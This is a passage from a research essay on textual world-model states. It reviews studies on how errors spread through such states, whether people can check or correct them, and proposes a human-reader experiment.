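Some of this advantage comes from training. The model that writes edits received two extra rewards, one for its intermediate predictions and one for beating predictions made directly from the history. On CEO-Bench its average lead was 5.6 points, but only 3.1 when both models had the same training. In seven text adventure games, the wording of the two models' predictions was about equally close to the real text on average (BLEU scores of 24.5 for the model that writes edits and 23.9 for the recursive one). But the recursive model's average error in predicting the game score was about twice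 as large (3.65 points against 1.73). When predicting one step ahead, a model that worked directly from the history was much better than either on both measures.

A high score also doesn't mean that the whole state is right. In one CEO-Bench example, a company's subscribers fell from 1,574 to 3. The model predicted 0 and scored 99.9 for its four figures. But it also predicted 509 cancellations when there were 16, an error that doesn't affect the score. A manager reading the forecast to understand why the company was losing customers would be misled.

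An agent can also keep a record of the mistakes it corrects. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a written list of beliefs about which changes will improve another AI system. Before each change, it writes down a prediction and the belief behind it. It then compares the prediction with the result and uses the comparison to add, revise, merge or remove beliefs. It keeps refuted beliefs in a separate log, so a reader can find out what the agent used to believe and which result changed it.

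### A false loss of $5,000 a week

To see how mistakes spread, Wang and colleagues added a false statement to the starting states of 67 simulated companies. It described an outside shock that was costing the company $5,000 a week. They left the planned actions unchanged and measured how many points the score fell.

| Model | 1 week ahead | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | Average over weeks 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
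| Recursive | 8.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Edits, after imitating GPT-5.2 (distillation) | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Edits, full training | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Literal use of the statement | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Adding an irrelevant statement about the response time of the company's software changed no model's average score by more than 0.3 points. So the damage came from what the false statement was about, not just from adding a line.

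The last row is a calculation for comparison. It assumes a company with $1 million in cash and a forecast that is perfect except that it wrongly subtracts $5,000 each week. After ten weeks, predicted cash would be $50,000 too low, an error of 5 percent. Since cash is one of four equally weighted figures, the score would fall by 1.25 points. The fall would be larger for a company with less cash.

The recursive model lost far more than this. If only its cash forecasts changed, a drop of 8 points after one week means the average error in cash grew by 32 percentage points. For a company with $1 million, that is $320,000, though the statement concerned only $5,000. A few forecasts that the scoring program couldn't read could account for much of the average drop, because each of them gets zero. The large loss therefore doesn't mean that the recursive model used the statement the way a reader would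 understand it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that recursion lets the false fact affect successive steps. That may explain why the recursive model's losses grew from 8 to 12 points, but not why it already lost more one week ahead, 8.0 points compared with 3.0. At one week, each model makes only one transition, so no predicted state has yet been used as input. The initial difference must come from something else, such as the training or the output format.

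### Two explanations for the 1.7

Wang and colleagues interpret the fully trained model's small loss of accuracy as robustness. The rest of the state describes the company's finances and recent trends, and the model may give those lines more weight than one that doesn't fit them. Training could teach this, because the model has to make good predictions from states it wrote itself, mistakes included. Its accuracy without the false statement also rose, from 83.2 after distillation to 87.1, so it didn't become robust by making worse predictions overall.

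But the model may also have learned to depend less on such statements. It can't ignore the whole state, because it has no other access to the history, but it could rely mostly on the figures for cash and subscribers and make little use of the sentences about causes and trends. An error in one of those sentences would then have little effect on the model's predictions, and neither would correcting it.

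The pattern over time gives some support to this explanation. A steady weekly loss should matter more the longer it lasts, but its effect on the fully trained model shrank from 3.0 points to 0.1. This evidence is weak because, for a company with $5 million, literal use would lower the score by only 0.25 points after ten weeks. The irrelevant statement moved this model's score by up to 1.2 points in individual weeks, so a 0.25-point effect would be too small to distinguish from noise.

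A better measure would be the change in predicted cash. If the model uses the statement as read, adding the statement should lower the ten-week forecast by about $50,000. A robust model might lower the forecast by less, and a model that ignores such statements wouldn't lower it at all. The total score doesn't isolate this change, since it can rise or fall depending on whether the original forecast was too high or too low.

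Wang and colleagues also tested whether predictions respond to the planned actions. They gave each of 60 other companies three possible futures, in which it spent heavily on growth, cut costs or carried on without special instructions. The model received the same starting state each time, with the actions from one of the futures. They measured how much closer its prediction was to the right outcome than to the other two, then subtracted the same measure for a forecaster that ignores actions. The fully trained model had a median advantage of 2.4 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier versions had no advantage, and models that predicted from the history did worse than the forecaster that ignored actions.

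In one published case, a company with $811,000 in cash spent heavily on growth and had $250,000 left after ten weeks. The model predicted that cash would fall to $595,000, a drop less than two-fifths as large as the actual one. Its one-week cash forecast was the same for all three scenarios, although cash in the growth scenario had already fallen to $762,000 by then.

In a second test, swapping the actions of one future for those of another had an average effect of only 0.56 points. Across the trained versions, the swap often left a company's score unchanged. The fully trained model therefore responds to its actions, but often weakly.

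These results show that the model isn't just extending past trends. They give little evidence for one explanation of the 1.7 over the other, because the state was the same in all three futures. A model could pass both tests by combining the actions with the company's current figures and ignoring the sentences around those figures.

### Testing true corrections

Some related evidence suggests that true corrections can help. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that overlook what they have just observed, such as an agent that sees a knife on a table and then goes looking for a knife. The researchers took 100 such cases from simulated households and added a description of the true situation to the agent's history. The agents then completed their tasks more often.

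A reader of textual states needs a slightly different experiment. The researchers added the description to the history instead of replacing the agent's mistaken view with a corrected one. The description also covered the true situation in general, which may have helped in ways that fixing a single mistake would not. The researchers measured success at tasks instead of predictions.

Wang, Leong and colleagues also taught agents to correct themselves. The agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with the observation, and updates a written belief. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, this raised success on unfamiliar household tasks from 70.8 to 79.1 percent, and on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 52.8 to 70.8 percent. A human reader can also use the written comparison to find the observation that should have changed the belief.

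Berthon and van der Schaar propose letting teachers edit a student's summary before the decoder uses it. One of their summaries correctly said that a student had trouble multiplying by 6, but wrongly added 7. If a teacher deleted the 7, the decoder should start to predict correct answers to questions such as 7 × 8. GPT-4o's accuracy with correct summaries makes this plausible for an ordinary decoder. A decoder trained together with its encoder may respond differently, as the private codes showed.

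The experiment that would decide between the two explanations is to plant true corrections and measure whether predictions improve. A researcher would compare the model's states with the simulator's records, find statements that are false, replace them with true ones and run the model again. The explanations predict different results for most kinds of edit:

| Edit to the state | If the model weighs statements against each other | If it makes little use of such statements |
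|---|---|---|
| Add a false statement that the other lines contradict | Little change | Little change |
| Add a false statement that no other line contradicts | The prediction follows the statement | Little change |
| Correct one false statement | The prediction improves, unless other lines repeat the mistake | Little change |
| Correct a false statement and every line that depends on it | The prediction improves | Little improvement from the corrected sentences |

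If the planted loss conflicted with the rest of the state, Wang and colleagues' test belongs in the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. The last row matters because a model that checks an edit against the rest of the state could reject a true correction. Suppose a state includes the false claims that a company is losing $20,000 a week and will run out of money by spring. If a reader corrects only the weekly loss, the claim about spring still supports the old figure, so the reader would have to find and change both.

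The corrections must be limited to what was true when the model wrote the state. Adding "A large customer will leave in week six" would improve the forecast by giving away part of the answer. The researcher should also edit some true but irrelevant details, to check that editing alone doesn't change the score. Deleting lines, as in Gao and colleagues' ablation reward, would not be enough, as the swapped containers showed. If the model uses certainty labels, the researcher could also test them by changing "possible" to "confirmed" when the records support it.

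The size of the improvement matters as well as its direction. Someone correcting a textual state needs to know how often a correction changes the forecast, and whether the forecast changes by roughly the right amount. Editing descriptions of activations, for example, changed Claude's rhymes only about half the time. If correcting a weekly loss from $20,000 to $8,000 raises the ten-week cash forecast by $120,000, the model is using the line the way a reader would understand it. If the forecast rises by only $5,000, the text has been corrected but the prediction has hardly changed.

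## Can people in fact check such text?

No published study appears to have asked people to read a world model's textual states and then predict its output, find planted errors or correct them. Gao and colleagues compared their states with a simulator's records, and the ABBEL researchers relied on their own reading of their agents' beliefs. Related experiments suggest that people can find a single error in a short text when they also have the source. People are much worse at telling which statements a model used, and nobody can reliably notice an omission by reading the state alone.

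### The closest experiments

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use a world model's output to diagnose a fault, though the output was images rather than text. An agent in a simulated world tried to make coffee and failed because the researchers had changed its surroundings, for example by moving an object it needed. The recipes were fictional, so participants could not rely much on common sense. Seventy people watched four such failures. For each, they chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Guessing would give the right combination one time in 16.

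Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt. Next to each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a generated image of how the scene should have looked for the agent to act correctly. The images significantly improved people's understanding of the agent. This is encouraging, but comparing two pictures is easier than comparing a list of facts with a world the reader can't see.

Film recommendation offers a closer parallel in text. Some recommender systems describe each user in words, mainly so that users can see and question what the system has inferred about them, according to *SteerEval* (2026). In *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built the textual states, trained a language model to write such profiles. A second model ranked films using only the profile, just as a decoder under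 strict mediation uses only the state. The reward for a profile was higher when the second model gave a higher rank to the film that the user chose next.

People and GPT-4 then each read a profile and predicted which of two films the user had chosen next. Each accuracy figure covers 450 cases, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| Text | Average length | People's accuracy | People's average time | GPT-4's accuracy |
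|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the user's earlier films | 465 words | 57.1% | 34.8 seconds | 75.6% |
| Profile from the untrained model | 292 words | 54.7% | 28.8 seconds | 73.3% |
| Profile from the trained model | 256 words | 58.9% | 29.2 seconds | 76.7% |

For the human readers, the difference between the two kinds of profile could easily be due to chance (p = 0.201). Training for prediction therefore did no visible harm to readability, but people learned little from any of the texts. The experiment also scored their guesses against the user's real choice instead of the recommender's prediction, so a person could do well by understanding the user without knowing what the recommender would do with the profile.

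### Which statement mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which parts of a text a model had used. They took written reasoning about school mathematics from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Each question highlighted one step and offered four earlier steps. Only one of the four would, if removed, have led the model to write a significantly different step in place of the highlighted one. Participants saw how this new step would begin and had to pick the earlier step whose removal led to it.

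The 80 participants answered 50 questions and were right 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Nobody scored above 48 percent. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42 percent). The average score was 37.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent for Qwen3.

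In this test, a step can count as mattering even if it changes only the method, as one of the easier questions shows. The model had worked out that 16 students remained in a dance class and needed a quarter of them. The highlighted step, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", depended on the step "Let me calculate 25% of 16". Without that step, the model would have started to multiply by 0.25 instead, which gives the same result. Some of the dependencies that people missed may also have affected only the method or the wording.

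The result suggests that people may struggle to tell, just by reading a state, which lines a decoder uses. Textual states should be somewhat easier to judge than mathematical reasoning, though. A model that loses one step of its reasoning still has the original problem and can often work out the missing information again, so a step that looks essential may not be. A decoder under strict mediation has no other source from which to recover a missing line. The action also narrows down which lines could matter, since "open drawer" is obviously about the drawer. But if the decoder used a line's position instead of its words, people would probably do no better than they did on the mathematics.

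### Spotting wrong answers

A reader may be able to catch mistakes without knowing how the model works. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people got a different kind of explanation.

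| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. This is a weaker effect than the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but the fall from 54 to 47 percent is only about one standard error, since each rate comes from about 100 judgements.

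People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent when they rated it as unhelpful. Asking readers whether a state is clear would therefore be a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

Other experiments also found that explanations can change people's trust in an AI more than they change people's accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the kind of explanation made no significant difference to people's accuracy, but neutral and mildly persuasive explanations tended to make them follow the AI more often. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check factual claims with an AI's help. Correct reasoning and expressions of certainty increased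 their trust, while expressions of uncertainty reduced it. If certainty labels in a textual state work the same way, a false line marked "confirmed" could be more harmful than the same line without a label.

In the most relevant study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors for people to find. They showed 50 students and other volunteers the same solutions in six formats, with the problem always visible. The solutions averaged about four steps, and some contained exactly one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

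| Format | Planted error located | False alarms on correct text | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without step-by-step reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

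Plain steps worked best, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. The exact ranking is uncertain because each person judged only one text per format in this part of the study, so each figure in the first two columns comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The comparison is also uneven because errors in the factual questions appeared in only two formats, the smaller problems and the template.

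False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose one state in 20 contains an error and readers perform as they did with plain steps. Out of 1,000 states, they would find about 48 of the 50 faulty ones but also raise about 73 false alarms, so only 40 percent of their warnings would be right. If they performed as they did with the series of smaller problems, only 19 percent of their warnings would be right.

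### Facts that can be looked up

Checking a state has one clear advantage over checking reasoning, because a person doesn't have to follow an argument. They can check in(key, drawer) by opening the drawer or searching the history. In one example from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which tested summaries of simulated medical records, an AI's summary said that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. A clinician looked at the full record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet.

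People can't detect some errors from the text alone. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the text memories of AI assistants and found that when the assistants stored a proposal the user had never responded to, they recorded it as confirmed 86 to 100 percent of the time. For example, an assistant might suggest Friday deliveries, get no reply and write "The user wants deliveries on Fridays". The sentence is clear and plausible, so a reader would need the original conversation to discover that the user never agreed.

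The advantage is also smaller outside a simulator. The history may be missing or too long to search, and checking the current state may require someone to go and look in the pantry. A predicted state is even harder to check because it describes what would happen after an action. If the agent chooses a different action, there will never be an outcome to compare it with.

### The line that isn't there

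A reader can find false statements in a state by checking each line, but this won't reveal a missing fact. For example, a list of a pantry's contents can look complete even if it leaves out the key. The transition and the decoder can't recover what the encoder missed, so a person may be the only one who could add it.

Omissions seem to be common in similar texts. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. The comments could include only the omissions that the physicians noticed.

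To find an omission, a reader has to check the history against the state, which takes far longer than reading the state alone. At the 58-to-1 ratio of Gao and colleagues' final TextWorld model, someone who reads 250 words a minute would need four minutes to read a 1,000-word history but only four seconds to read the state. Having to read both removes much of the benefit of a summary.

Longer states leave out less but are harder to read. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in long reasoning said the length overwhelmed them. They asked for shorter texts with the key assumptions highlighted, and relied on web searches and their own knowledge to check individual steps. The film profiles suggest that some shortening does little harm. Halving the maximum length from 512 to 256 tokens lowered the recommender's ranking score by 2 percent, while cutting it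 to 64 tokens lowered the score by 35 percent.

The format can make some omissions visible. If a state had to include an entry for the contents of every container, a key left out of the state would show up as "drawer: contents unknown", and a player who remembered opening the drawer would notice. A free list of facts would not show the omission. But a fixed form covers only the kinds of fact its designer thought of, and the encoder could still fill in an entry wrongly.

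### Language models as stand-in readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the reader. In the film experiment, GPT-4 scored about 18 percentage points higher than people on all three texts, so testing only GPT-4 would have overstated how much people could learn from them. GPT-4 may have scored higher partly because it had more background information about the films.

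People and GPT-4 ranked the three texts in the same order, which Gao, Dai and colleagues take as a sign that training preserved readability. But two unrelated rankings of three texts would match one time in six, and the differences between the texts were small.

Models that stand in for human readers can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Roytburg and colleagues gave weaker models reasoning that had led a stronger model to a wrong answer. Some of the weaker models still reached the right answer, and did so more often when the reasoning came from a model whose text was generally easy to continue. Some of the stronger model's errors may have been only in the formatting. Still, a correct prediction from a model reader doesn't prove that the state was correct, because the reader may have corrected its errors.

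Berthon and van der Schaar used GPT-5 to compare summaries of 200 simulated students with the true descriptions. GPT-5 graded, among other things, how many of each student's misconceptions the summary mentioned and how many it listed that the student didn't have. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy when the truth is known, but GPT-5 may favour text like its own, and it gave its own summaries the highest overall grade. The grades don't show whether a teacher would understand the summaries or notice what they left out.

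To validate a model as a stand-in for human checkers, researchers would have to give people and the model the same states and questions, then compare their answers one by one. Similar average scores aren't enough, because the model might fail on different states from the ones that mislead people. The test states should include planted omissions, private codes and false lines. Several people should check each state, because people disagree. When Lim and colleagues asked which step of a solution led most directly to the answer, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fair standard is that the model should agree with a person about as often as another person does.

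Even a validated model would be a poor guide to how long people take to check a state. It can process 600 lines in seconds, but we can't infer from that how much a person could check in half a minute.

### A direct test

A study of textual states could combine the best parts of these designs. The states would come from a trained, strictly mediated model playing text games, so the researchers would have complete records of what was true. Each participant would have a short lesson on the predicates and then do three tasks.

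| Task | What the participant does | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Reads a state and an action, then chooses the model's prediction from four options | How often the choice matches the model's real prediction, especially when that prediction is wrong |
| Find the fault | Decides whether the state has a false line, a missing fact or no fault, and says what it is | Share of each kind of fault found, false alarms and time taken |
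| Correct the state | Edits the text | Change in observation F1 when the model runs again from the edited state |

The prediction task should include many cases where the model is wrong. Otherwise people could score well by working out what would really happen, without understanding the model. Unusual arrangements, like the stove in the bedroom, would again make common sense less useful.

Four groups would do the tasks with different material: the latest observation alone, the state alone, the history alone, or the state with a searchable history. The two groups without a state would do only the prediction task. Comparing the groups would show whether the state helps people predict the model's output and whether it saves time. A fifth group would read correct states written from the game's records. If that group also did badly, the problem would be the format or the task, not what the model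 had written.

For the fault-finding task, a third of the states would have a false line, a third would have an omission, and the rest would be correct. Using states of 10, 40 and 160 lines, each with a one-minute limit, would show how quickly performance falls with length. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of errors in the memories of AI assistants, describes a useful method for planting omissions. A language model removes everything that states or implies a particular fact, leaves the other details alone and gives no hint that anything is missing. The researchers should then run the decoder to confirm that the missing fact changes a prediction. The test should also include some of the model's own mistakes, like fried(cookbook), since planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

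The study wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need about 350 independent judgements per group. If each person makes 12 judgements and these are slightly correlated (0.05), the number rises to about 550, or 46 people per group. Comparing several lengths or kinds of fault would require more judgements.

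Another group should read states in which a program has swapped the names of two rooms. The program would swap them back before the decoder receives the text. People who took the words literally would get the questions about those rooms wrong. If this group did as well as the people who read ordinary states, they must have been guessing from what they knew about the game, and the test would have to be redesigned.
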